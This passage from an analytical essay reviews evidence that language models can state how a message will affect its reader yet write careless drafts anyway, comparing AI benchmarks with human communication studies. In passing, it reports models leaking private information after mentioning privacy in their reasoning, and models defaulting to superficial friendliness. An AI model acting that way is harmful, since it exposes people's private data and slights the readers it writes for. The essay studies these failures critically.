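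More surprisingly, Mixtral, another open model, did worse when it first predicted the partner's move and then chose its own with that prediction in the prompt. Its regret rose from 0.542 to 0.643, even though 92.0% of its predictions were correct. When Riemer and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B the partner's actual next move, its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximizing the reward. A simple program that learned from scratch by trial and error had a regret of 0.083.

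So a reminder that nearly solved the problem for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleToM was not enough here. A model can't make use of knowing that its partner will play rock if it can't reliably work out that paper beats rock when the prompt contains a long record of earlier rounds. Riemer and colleagues think that long record is the main difficulty. Failures like these come from being unable to reason from a belief that was already in the text, rather than from overlooking it.

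A reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reversed the pattern against partners with a fixed move, playing better than it predicted. Its regret was 0.074, slightly better than the simple program's. But it predicted its partners' moves correctly only 63.7% of the time, and if it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.544. Against a partner whose moves depended on the model's own, it played and predicted badly. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the difference between literal and functional theory of mind a knowing-doing gap, but the gap can clearly go in either direction.

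These games are very different from emails, since they have a best move that anyone can calculate. The models tested are also old by now. Still, the results show that a model can make correct predictions about another agent and almost never choose a suitable response, even when the response is one word.

### Sharing information in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models on household tasks that two or more agents carry out together in a simulated 3D home. Each agent has some private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a limited number of messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object should go in, while only another can reach that cabinet. The agents succeed if everything ends up where it should be.

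At the end, each agent answers questions about what the others know, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Juneja and colleagues call the two scores literal and functional theory of mind, following Riemer and colleagues.

In the headline result, seven frontier models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions and 0.0% on completing the tasks, both on the hard tasks. But the 45.0% is the average score on a single attempt, while the 0.0% is the share of tasks that a model completed on all three of its attempts. On single attempts, the models completed 5.2% of the hard tasks on average. When both scores require success on all three attempts, the averages are 16.4% on the questions and 0.0% on the tasks. The gap is large on either measure, but smaller than in the headline result.

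There is also a standard set of tasks. The table shows the single-attempt scores for the four models with complete results, and the average for all seven. (For the other three, Juneja and colleagues counted missing attempts as failures.)

| Model | Standard, tasks completed | Standard, belief questions | Hard, tasks completed | Hard, belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
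| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Average of all seven | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the standard tasks, there is no gap on average between how well the models answered the questions and how well they completed the tasks, and both Gemini models did better on the tasks. The gap appears only on the hard tasks, where completion fell and scores on the questions more than doubled.

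The way the hard tasks were written may explain part of this. An AI agent wrote all the tasks, using existing ones as examples. For the hard set, 90% of its examples were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This makes the new tasks more likely to contain whatever causes models to fail to act, but it doesn't make the belief questions harder. Such a test will tend to show lower scores for acting than for answering belief questions, even if models have no special difficulty using their beliefs.

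Low completion rates can also arise because a task requires several right choices, whereas a question about one belief requires only one right answer. If an agent must make five choices and gets each right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 8% of such tasks.

Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if agents could complete it when each of them had all the private information, so the models weren't failing just because they couldn't find the kitchen or open a fridge. But sharing all the information also removes the need to plan who should tell whom, in what order and with how few messages. A model could fail at that planning even if it had accurate beliefs about its partners and tried to use them.

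Another difficulty is that the belief questions come at the end, when an agent may know things it didn't know when it had to act. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the agent failed to use what it knew at the time.

The best evidence that the models overlooked their partners comes from 40 failures that Juneja and colleagues examined, 37 of which they traced to problems with sharing or using information. In seven, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part of the job, such as opening a fridge, but never made sure that the agent who needed to know found out. Another agent repeatedly asked its partner to do something in a room that the partner couldn't enter.

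These are mistakes in messages, so they are closer to drafting than anything in SimpleToM or rock, paper, scissors. An agent that doesn't tell its partner about the open fridge resembles a model that doesn't tell Dana about the new meeting day. But Juneja and colleagues didn't stop the agent as it wrote and ask it, in a separate conversation, whether its partner knew that the fridge was open. The answer would have shown whether the agent overlooked something it could state. I think the zero on the hard tasks mostly reflects their difficulty, and the examined failures suggest that neglect is one of the reasons.

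### Forecasting a conversation

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is another test, and it uses real conversations between people, taken from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In the retrospective task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the right description of a speaker's mental state from four options. The questions cover beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust. In the prospective task, the model is given only a description of the speaker's mental state and picks which of four passages came next in the conversation.

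Yadav and colleagues tested 14 models. The ranges below cover the three kinds of conversation, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Retrospective | Prospective |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |

Except for Gemini 3 Pro, the models that could identify a mental state almost perfectly did about as badly as guessing, or worse, at predicting what it would lead to. The task is possible, since a professional counsellor correctly answered a sample of 20 of these prospective questions. One of the paper's authors got 80%, as did Gemini 3 Pro.

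However, the two tasks give the model different information, which weakens this as evidence of unused beliefs. Yadav and colleagues deliberately withheld the conversation in the prospective task, to prevent models from choosing a passage just because it stayed on the same topic. They found that models did better when they could see more of the conversation. A model writing an email can see the whole request, so its situation is more like the one in which models did well.

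Random guessing would get about 25% of the answers right, so something must have drawn the models that scored lower to the wrong passages. GPT-4o wrote those passages to closely resemble the right one, and Yadav and colleagues concede that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain in the options. When they replaced the wrong passages with ones from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's accuracy on the counselling conversations rose to 95%.

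GPT-4o also helped produce the answers to the retrospective questions. Professional verifiers checked those answers, but GPT-4o's involvement could still have made them easier for other language models to recognise. Three crowd workers scored only 24% to 32% on these questions, which Yadav and colleagues attribute partly to lapses of concentration.

Another experiment gave two weak Mistral models Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the counselling questions, with references to the answer labels masked. On the prospective task, one model's score rose from about 6% to 60% and the other's from 7% to 49%. GPT-5's reasoning barely helped them. The weaker models seemed able to follow a good argument from a mental state to a conversation even if they couldn't produce one, but Gemini's reasoning worked by eliminating the wrong passages, so they may mostly have been reading off its conclusion.

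DialToM calls its prospective task functional, but the model only predicts what other people will say, which is literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definitions. A functional version would have the model write the counsellor's next reply and would test whether that reply suits the client.

### Theory of mind that nobody asks for

In all of these tests, the prompt indicates, more or less directly, that somebody's beliefs or behaviour matter. In *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) argue that AI research relies too heavily on such prompts. They distinguish prompted reasoning about other minds, which a question or cue sets off, from spontaneous reasoning, which happens without one, unintentionally and perhaps uncontrollably.

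Gurney and colleagues worry mainly that a test question can cue the test-taker to consider someone's beliefs. In a classic test for children, Sally hides a marble, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. The child can tell from the question that Sally's view matters. A system that passes many tests like this may have learned how to answer such questions but never consider anyone's beliefs unless asked. Gurney and colleagues conclude that an AI system with human-level social abilities should both respond to social questions and reason about people's mental states without being prompted. For example, it might recognise, unprompted, that someone is searching for something and offer to help.

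The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. The definition also needs adapting to language models, which write only when prompted. "Unintentional" and "uncontrollable" describe human thought, and it isn't clear what they would mean for a model. A workable test is whether the output takes into account the mental states of the people involved when the prompt sets a task without mentioning them. The manager's request for an email to Dana is such a prompt.

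Even when a model infers someone's state of mind without a prompt, it may not be clear what the model should do with that inference. Gurney and colleagues imagine an AI shopping assistant watching someone buy an expensive treat. She may be celebrating a success at work, in which case a comment about her budget would spoil the moment, or she may be about to overdraw her account, in which case she would want to know. It would be a mistake to score the assistant on whether it says something, because a considerate assistant will sometimes say nothing. A draft can likewise take Dana's feelings into account without mentioning them, and the only sign may be a clause that the model left out.

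## Do people show the same gap?

People also overlook things they know about their audience. In some experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues, adults knew what another person could see or understand but didn't use that knowledge. In others, adults misjudged how well they had been understood, even when asked, which is closer to ignorance than to neglect.

### Describing a triangle in a hurry

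In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, Horton and Keysar (1996) asked whether speakers consider what a listener can see while planning a sentence or only when checking it afterwards. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Common Ground* describe the design. A participant describes an object, such as a triangle, to a listener. The participant can also see a smaller triangle, which the listener sees in only one of the two conditions.

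Calling the target "the large triangle" makes sense if both people can see the smaller triangle. If the listener can't see the smaller one, "large" is unnecessary, because the listener sees only one triangle.

Speakers who could take their time based their descriptions on what the listener could see. Speakers under time pressure relied on the smaller triangle as much when it was hidden from the listener as when it was visible to both. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say from their own point of view and then check the plan for anything that conflicts with common ground. Speakers in a hurry have less time to check for such conflicts.

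This behavior is quite similar to neglect, because the speakers had the information about the listener's view and used it when they had time. However, Horton and Keysar compared the speakers' descriptions with other descriptions, not with answers to a question about the listener. Including an unnecessary "large" in a description also does much less harm than slighting someone.

People sometimes notice a problem with a word only after they have said it. In *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?*, speakers had to describe a bat (the animal) when a baseball bat was also in view. They only sometimes avoided the word "bat". But once they had used it for one object, they consistently avoided it for the other.

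People can usually reread an email before sending it, so the unhurried speakers may be the better comparison. But a writer who rereads an email still knows what she meant, which can make it seem clearer than it is.

### When the sender gives the wrong answer too

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. In a sentence like "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", for example, either person might be on the bicycle. The speakers then estimated whether their listener had understood the intended meaning.

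According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, 40 pairs of people took part. They used 12 sentences with an ambiguous structure and four with an ambiguous word. The speakers consistently expected to be understood more often than they were. They thought the meaning had come across in nearly half the cases where the listener had misunderstood. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that speakers were still overconfident when warned about the ambiguity, because they believed their intonation had made the meaning clear. They were less overconfident about ambiguous words, perhaps because they realised that intonation couldn't show which sense of a word they meant.

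Keysar and Henly also had people who knew the intended meaning overhear the speakers. These overhearers didn't systematically overestimate how often the listener would understand. So knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain the speakers' overconfidence, and trying to convey that meaning seems to have contributed.

An overhearer is in roughly the same position as a model that reads the manager's request and a finished email in a fresh conversation, while a speaker is more like a model judging an email it has just written in the same conversation. If people are less reliable judges of their own messages, then in the paired design we shouldn't compare their answers about those messages with a model's answers in a fresh conversation.

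Email makes the problem worse, because the reader can't hear the writer's voice. In five experiments, Kruger, Epley and colleagues found that people tend to think they communicate better by email than they do (*Egocentrism over e-mail*, 2005). The British Psychological Society describes one experiment in which people emailed a joke to someone else. Those who had first watched a video of the joke being performed were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipient would find it. They could still hear the comedian's delivery, but the recipient had only the words. If Dana's manager had written the clause about a clear picture herself, she might have heard it in her own friendly tone and missed the comparison.

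People also tend to overestimate how quickly the sender expects a reply when they receive a non-urgent work email outside office hours.

Readers don't reliably notice when they have misunderstood something, either. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes an experiment in which Chinese speakers tried to convey particular meanings of ambiguous phrases to Chinese listeners. The listeners understood the intended meaning about 44% of the time, but the speakers thought they had been understood 70% of the time, and the listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time. So a manager can't assume that an email was clear just because nobody asked about it.

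Familiarity can make people more confident without making them understand better. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when they heard Spanish than when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin speakers overestimated it more when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Keysar's lab has also found that people can overestimate how well they communicate with close friends. In a study of hospital interns handing over their patients, the incoming intern failed to identify the information the departing intern considered most important in 60% of cases, although the interns rated the handovers highly.

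These are serious failures of communication, but they don't match the definition of neglect, because the senders were wrong when asked how well they had been understood. In Dana's case, the model gives the right answer when asked.

### Acting as if a partner can see what you see

A better match comes from experiments in which adults follow someone else's instructions. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) describe the best-known version, from *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* by Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003). Two people sit on opposite sides of a grid of compartments. The director, who can't see everything in the grid, tells the other person which objects to move.

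Suppose the participant and the director can both see a cassette tape, but only the participant can see a roll of sticky tape. The director asks for "the tape". She doesn't know the roll is there, so she must mean the cassette, and the participant should move it. Adults often reached for the object hidden from the director. They surely understood that a person can't ask for something she doesn't know about, but they didn't reliably use this when interpreting the request.

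The usual explanation is that using such knowledge takes effort. In *Reflexively mindblind* (2010), Lin and colleagues at Keysar's lab found that people with less working memory were worse at using their theory of mind to interpret a speaker's instructions, as were people doing a second task that demanded attention. Other work from the lab suggests that adults start from their own perspective and then adjust it. In one comparison, adults started out as egocentric as children but were better at correcting themselves.

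Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, question this reading of the errors. The directors in these experiments followed a script. A real director would know that some compartments were hidden from her, and would probably say "the cassette tape" to be safe. The listener may reasonably expect that much help, and so put less effort into working out what the director can see. Hawkins and Goodman found that the scripted instructions were less informative than what people would naturally say, and that listeners made fewer errors when directors could speak freely. On this account, the errors come from a sensible assumption about how people talk, which is itself a use of theory of mind.

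Rubio Fernandez (2017), in *The director task*, found that participants can do well through selective attention alone, by attending only to the compartments that are open on both sides, without thinking about the director's beliefs. Many later versions of the task replaced the director with a static figure on a screen, and participants had to pretend that it was giving the instructions. However, Rubio Fernandez also found that people do keep track of what a real director knows.

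Researchers can separate attention from theory of mind by giving people an arbitrary rule about which objects to ignore. Adults make more errors when they have to use the speaker's perspective than when they follow the rule. But they also make egocentric errors when the instructions describe an equivalent task without mentioning anyone's perspective. So thinking about another person seems to add some difficulty, but it isn't the only source of the errors.

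Hawkins and Goodman seem right that scripted instructions give a poor estimate of how often these errors happen in ordinary conversation, just as tasks chosen to cause leaks give a poor estimate of the leakage rate in ordinary emails. But that doesn't mean adults always use what they know. Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers failed to adapt to the other person's view even though they weren't responding to an uncooperative script.

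### Infants may show the reverse

Coburn and colleagues note that most children under four fail tests that ask directly about false beliefs, such as the one about Sally's marble. Most typically developing children pass by age six.

Infants can't answer such questions, so researchers measure how long they look at an event, assuming that they look longer at something they didn't expect. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) describe an experiment with two boxes, a doll and a toy skunk. While an adult was away, the doll went into a plain box and the skunk into a box with a tuft of hair showing. The adult wanted the doll, and the hair looked like the doll's, so she would be expected to reach for the box with the hair. When she returned, infants looked longer if she reached for the plain box, where the doll really was. When she had watched the toys being hidden, infants instead looked longer if she reached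 for the box with the hair.

If these infants were reasoning about the adult's false belief, they did so years before children can reliably answer a question about one. That would be the opposite of neglect as defined, because children would succeed when no one asks them and fail when asked directly. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) defend the false-belief interpretation. They propose that infants have one system for tracking what people want and what they can find out, and another for beliefs that conflict with reality. In their view, young children can represent a false belief but fail the direct question because answering it makes extra demands.

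But the infant evidence is much weaker than the evidence from children's answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls infant false belief a contentious issue with many contradictory findings, and singles out a claim by Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) that infants understand false beliefs. It adds that most researchers still think children develop theory of mind in the preschool years. Differences in looking time are also only indirect evidence about beliefs, since infants might look longer because of some feature of the scene unrelated to what the adult thinks.

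People sometimes do worse when they aren't asked about a belief than when they are. When someone has a false belief about what an object is, the automatic eye movements of three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults don't show that they anticipate what that person will do. Yet people can reason flexibly about such beliefs in words. This gap runs in the same direction as neglect, but it involves quick glances, and a person writing an email has more time to think.

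### What a fair comparison would need

Adults understand that other people can't see through a screen, but they sometimes act as if they had forgotten it. So when a model answers correctly but drafts carelessly, the careless draft alone doesn't show that the model answered without understanding. The human evidence doesn't show that the model does understand, either.

The cause may also differ. Limited time and attention explain many of the human errors, but a model asked to write two sentences to Dana isn't in a hurry or doing a second task. Even if people and models made the same mistakes, we would need separate evidence about why the models make them.

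People don't always show as large a gap as models do. For example, they had much less trouble than models with SimpleToM's applied questions, although the test didn't involve writing messages.

A fair human baseline would give people the same drafting requests that the models receive, with no more information about Dana. They would write as the manager's assistant, since a real manager would know things the model doesn't. They would need a realistic amount of time and some reason to care about the result. Readers in Dana's position would then score the drafts without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

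The direct question is harder to test with people, because they can't start a fresh conversation as a model can. Someone who has just answered a question about how Dana will feel will probably think about feelings when writing the next email. The researchers could collect all the drafts first and later ask about messages that somebody else wrote, including harmless ones. Participants would still remember the scenarios, so a delay of a week or two would help. Alternatively, each person could write drafts for half the scenarios and answer questions about the other half. That avoids the reminder, but it gives only average scores, from which the researchers could calculate only a range for the neglect rate.

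Nobody appears to have tested whether people's drafts overlook social implications that they can state when asked. Nguyen and colleagues came fairly close with a game in which people and models wrote awkward workplace emails to the same fictional recipients. But their requests drew attention to the recipient's reaction, and they compared the emails with each other rather than with the writers' own answers. A similar game could provide most of the missing evidence if the requests were more neutral and the same players later judged other people's emails.

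## Why would a model leave unused what it can state?

Time pressure may explain some human lapses, but a model's careless drafts need another explanation. There are five main candidates:

1. The request doesn't bring up Dana's reaction.
2. Her reaction comes up, but completing the task outweighs it.
3. Post-training has given the model a default manner that varies little with the reader.
4. Judging a message and composing one are different tasks, and a model can be better at one of them.
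5. The question supplied context that the draft lacked.

More than one of these may apply to the same email.

### Nothing in the request brings Dana up

A model asked for a short email is likely to use ordinary business phrases, whether or not they suit Dana. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, models often stick to learned patterns even when the context changes. The survey reports that some researchers blame the training objective, because predicting the next token favours completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning.

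If this explanation is right, mentioning the reader should improve a draft even when it adds no facts, much as repeating a model's own answer back to it helped on SimpleToM. Models that reason before they act should also do better if their reasoning reaches the relevant point.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found something like this when it tested whether agents recognise that they need an external tool and whether they then use one. It measures the gap as

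$$P(\text{judged correctly, acted wrongly})-P(\text{judged wrongly, acted correctly})$$

On tasks that always required a tool, the gap was 42.58 percentage points for a large Qwen3 model that doesn't reason first and 1.96 points for its reasoning counterpart.

This support may be weaker than it looks, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out in the formula. If we add the cases where both judgement and action were right to each term, we get the average accuracy of the judgements minus the average accuracy of the actions. A gap of about 2 points could therefore mean that nearly all the mismatches have gone, or that 20% of cases go wrong in one direction and 18% in the other. The two Qwen3 models also differ in their training. And a model that reasons about a task will usually consider which tools it needs, but it may reason about an email without ever considering Dana.

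A consideration can also be in the text without affecting what the model does. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a test in which a model computes scores for three options and then picks one, with the scores determining the right choice. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on 13.7% of steps, and on those steps it picked the right option only 41.6% of the time, while a random pick would be right a third of the time. PaperGuide's own model, which is the same size, reached 50.3%.

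These are small models doing arithmetic, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current assistant would treat Dana. But they show that a reminder can fail even when it is the model's own correct conclusion.

### The task outweighs Dana's reaction

In much post-training, people rate a model's replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) notes that these ratings reward fluent, confident and agreeable responses. Someone rating the email to Dana would see whether it is well written and does what the manager asked. Dana doesn't rate it, so her reaction affects the rating only if the rater thinks of it. A model trained this way could give her feelings a little weight and still give much more to producing a complete, helpful-looking email.

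We would then expect some models to mention Dana's feelings in their reasoning and write the hurtful clause anyway. In PrivacyLens, for example, models sometimes leaked private information after mentioning privacy in their reasoning. We would also expect models to avoid a slight when they can do so without making the response less useful. The email to Dana doesn't fit that prediction well, because the manager never asked for a reason and the model could have left it out, though an email that gives a reason may look more helpful. The explanation fits MPCI-Bench better, where withholding the photograph could leave the agent with nothing to send.

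But a model that mentions a consideration and then acts against it hasn't necessarily given priority to something else. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models fail to turn accurate beliefs into the best actions, even after stating those beliefs. It suggests that the failure may lie in how the model passes on or combines the information, rather than in its final decision rule. If so, the belief doesn't reach the final decision in a usable form.

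Researchers could tell these explanations apart by varying how much being considerate conflicts with the task. If the manager says that the email needn't give a reason and the slight disappears, the model probably included the clause for completeness. If the clause stays, competition with the task is a less likely explanation.

### One friendly manner for everyone

Post-training also shapes how a model sounds. An assistant that has learned to be warm, positive and quick to give reasons may write that way to everyone. This might be how the clause "so that the board gets a clear picture" got into Dana's email. It sounds like a pleasant, constructive reason, and it would be harmless in most emails.

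In *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found errors that fit this explanation. They gave 13 models social situations from Reddit posts and had them choose among four responses to each. The correct answer was the consensus of the most endorsed Reddit replies. The best model, GPT-3.5, scored 55.2%. The researchers then examined 50 wrong answers from each model. For most models, the most common cause was what they call superficial friendliness, in which the model follows a fixed friendly pattern instead of responding to the situation. For example, models recommended tolerance toward someone who had harmed the person in the story, however serious the harm.

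Prompts that told the models to show high social intelligence lowered their scores, and the models did better when told to be disagreeable than when told to be agreeable. Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreeable personality happened to offset the models' excessive friendliness. If so, the models already had some of the relevant knowledge, but their default manner kept them from using it.

They also suspect that training on human ratings produced the friendliness, but they didn't test this. A proper test would compare the same model before and after that training. Their results include the original davinci model, which had no such training, but it scored 0.4%. Random guessing would get 25%, so davinci probably wasn't giving usable answers.

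A bigger difficulty is that Xu and colleagues' models were answering questions. If a friendly default leads a model to choose the wrong response when asked, it will probably also lead the model to say, when asked, that Dana will appreciate the email, which is ignorance by the definition used here. Such a default explains neglect only if it affects drafts more than answers. It might well do so, since a model has to make a claim about Dana in particular to answer a question about her but can write a fluent, polite email without being specific to anyone.

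In C-ISA, models often missed the style that a user wanted, but they wrote much shorter replies to the arrogant boss than to the interviewer. So the default manner would have to be a strong tendency rather than a fixed style. If this tendency is part of the explanation, changing Dana from a nervous new employee into the manager's oldest friend should change the model's answers about her reaction more than its drafts.

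### Judging an email is different from writing one

When a model judges the email to Dana, it can read the whole text, including the comparison between her and Tom. When it writes the email, it has to write "so that" before the rest of the clause exists. Unless it has planned ahead, it can't consider the finished sentence before writing it, and it normally can't go back and delete it afterward. A model could therefore write slights that it would easily spot when reading.

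If that is the cause, models should show similar gaps in tasks unrelated to other people's feelings. They do, though not every gap is a case of a model failing to use what it can state.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, had models produce an answer and then judge it. In their opening example, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but then said that "7 + 8 = 15" was false. A model that approved every answer would look perfectly consistent, so on some tasks they also had the model produce a deliberately wrong answer, which it should then reject. On other tasks, the model had to pick out its own answer from two options in random order. A model that chose at random would be consistent 50% of the time.

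GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, but this varied enormously with the task:

| Task | GPT-4's consistency |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 95.3% |
| Rewriting a sentence in a given style | 94.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% |
| Changing one number in an equation to reach a target | 62.0% |
| Writing in line with a persona that conflicts with the task | 52.0% |

Of these tasks, rewriting a sentence is the closest to drafting an email. The model might, for example, have to make a sentence more humorous and then say which version is funnier. GPT-4 nearly always chose its own rewrite. If it favoured its emails as consistently, it would rarely object to them when asked, so there would be few cases where it could state an implication it had overlooked while drafting. But the humour question is about the quality the model was told to produce, whereas a slight in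 an email is an unrequested side effect, which a model can miss while still doing what it was told.

Even if writing and judging are different tasks for a model, training can make them more consistent. Li and colleagues trained a weaker model, Alpaca-30B, further on the cases in which its answers and judgements agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its writing and its judging improved, although nobody had labelled the answers as right or wrong.

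*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) describes a gap in the opposite direction. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a dialogue and summarising an article. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at writing an answer but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a set. Both models did so on seven. On one summarising task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

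GPT-4 also wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house. When asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one design.

The hypothesis compares models with people, so this result doesn't quite show that models write better than they judge. If a model writes better than people but judges worse than they do, judging could still be easier for it than writing. Even so, the result counts against any general rule that a model will recognise the faults in its own writing.

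One proposed cause is still relevant to Dana. *The Generative AI Paradox* suggests that models learn to write text that is typical of its kind rather than right for the individual case, so they get the style right at the expense of details. That would produce fluent emails with unsuitable clauses. Whether those clauses showed neglect would depend on how well the model answered when asked about them.

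### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a case that looks a lot like neglect. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few well-chosen questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who can explain a haiku properly, for example, can generally recognise one. Models may answer the same questions correctly and still misuse the concept in ways that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

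In a test of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When their definition was correct, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples, 0.55, corresponds to about 28% wrong answers, because the scale sets chance performance at 1.

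But being able to define a slight doesn't show that a model can find the one in Dana's email. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to the paired design. The model wrote either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. For some of the models, the table compares how often they disagreed with themselves in this experiment with how often they failed to produce a correct example in the first one. The published disagreement scores also use the scale where 1 means chance, so the table gives half of each score as the disagreement rate.

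| Model | Failed to produce a correct example | Disagreed with itself about its own output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 | 43% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 2% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 failed to produce correct examples about equally often, but DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever disagreed with itself. If the experiments are comparable, DeepSeek-R1 mostly didn't recognise its mistakes when it saw them, which is ignorance rather than neglect. GPT-4o disagreed with itself often enough that many of its failures could resemble neglect, though some of the disagreements will be good examples that it wrongly rejected. We can't match individual failures to disagreements because the first experiment set extra conditions, such as the number of players in a game.

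The difference between those two models matters more for Dana than the averages do, because asking a model about its text may help with one model but not with another whose text is equally flawed.

### Values that models declare and choices they make

Multiple-choice tests show another gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. They also answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 3,000 real situations from Reddit. Each question offered four possible actions, each reflecting a different value.

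In one situation, a mother learns that her son's father is taking the boy to his new partner's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She could insist that he consult her in future, suggest a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on how much her son will enjoy the day, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

The correlation between the values the models declared and the values behind their choices was only 0.32. For 47 people who did a shorter version of the same test, it was 0.41. Each correlation is based on ten values, so such a small difference is very weak evidence that models are less consistent than people.

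Neither figure clearly measures a failure to act on values. The models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher, and with the average choices of the human participants at 0.99. This suggests that some actions were better advice than others. Someone can care a great deal about tradition and still think that a lecture on family traditions is a poor way to settle an argument about a bouncy castle.

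Huang and colleagues' second experiment is more like the paired design because it used the same questions twice. Four models first picked the action that best reflected a given value, and were right 88.7% of the time on average. They then answered as a person who holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average. On questions that a model had got right the first time, the drop reached 10%, but some drop was inevitable because accuracy on those questions started at 100%.

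So the models could mostly act on a value when the prompt named it. The manager doesn't mention Dana's feelings in the request, and the model has to write a sentence instead of choosing one.

### The question supplied something that the draft lacked

A question can also give the model information it didn't have when it wrote the draft. If that information explains the whole difference between the draft and the answer, the model was missing context rather than neglecting something it knew.

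The same problem can affect how researchers score a reply. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examines how a small Llama model handles emotion in conversations. The paper's emotion labels describe the speaker's whole situation, but the model replied to only the first thing the speaker said. If that didn't reveal the labelled emotion, the reply could miss it because the model lacked the information to identify it.

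If missing context explains the gap, the gap should close when the request and the question contain exactly the same facts. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would narrow the gap in any of the earlier studies.

This explanation can't account for everything, because the reminder on SimpleToM helped without adding any facts, and the model's answer about Dana relies only on the request and the email. The email didn't exist when the model began writing, but that difference arises whenever anyone judges a finished text, and it has to do with composing rather than with what the manager left out.

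### What goes on inside a model as it writes?

The most direct way to choose between these explanations would be to check whether the model represents Dana's likely reaction while it writes the email. Researchers look for such representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. No published experiment appears to have probed for a reader's likely reaction while a model drafts a message. The nearest work examines emotions, privacy norms and decisions about tools.

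Models represent emotions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), probes identified the emotion most reliably from about the middle layers onwards. In a Llama model with 16 layers, accuracy stopped improving after the tenth. But these models were inferring an emotion, which is closer to answering a direct question than to writing a draft.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model has separate representations for the emotions of whoever is speaking and of the other speaker. Strengthening or weakening the representations changes the model's behaviour, so they aren't merely by-products. These representations are probably the most promising starting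 point for a study of drafting. However, the manager and the model are talking about Dana, who isn't a speaker in their conversation and hasn't reacted yet.

*From Encoding to Generation* traces emotion from a person's message to the model's reply, but its results are correlations. A probe can show that information about an emotion is available without showing that the model uses it to choose its words.

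The privacy study described earlier, *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, has a different limitation. It took its probe readings while the prompt asked for a judgement, before the model had written anything. The probes separated appropriate from inappropriate disclosures almost perfectly, but the prompt had already raised the issue, so the result doesn't show that the same representation is active when the model is answering a message.

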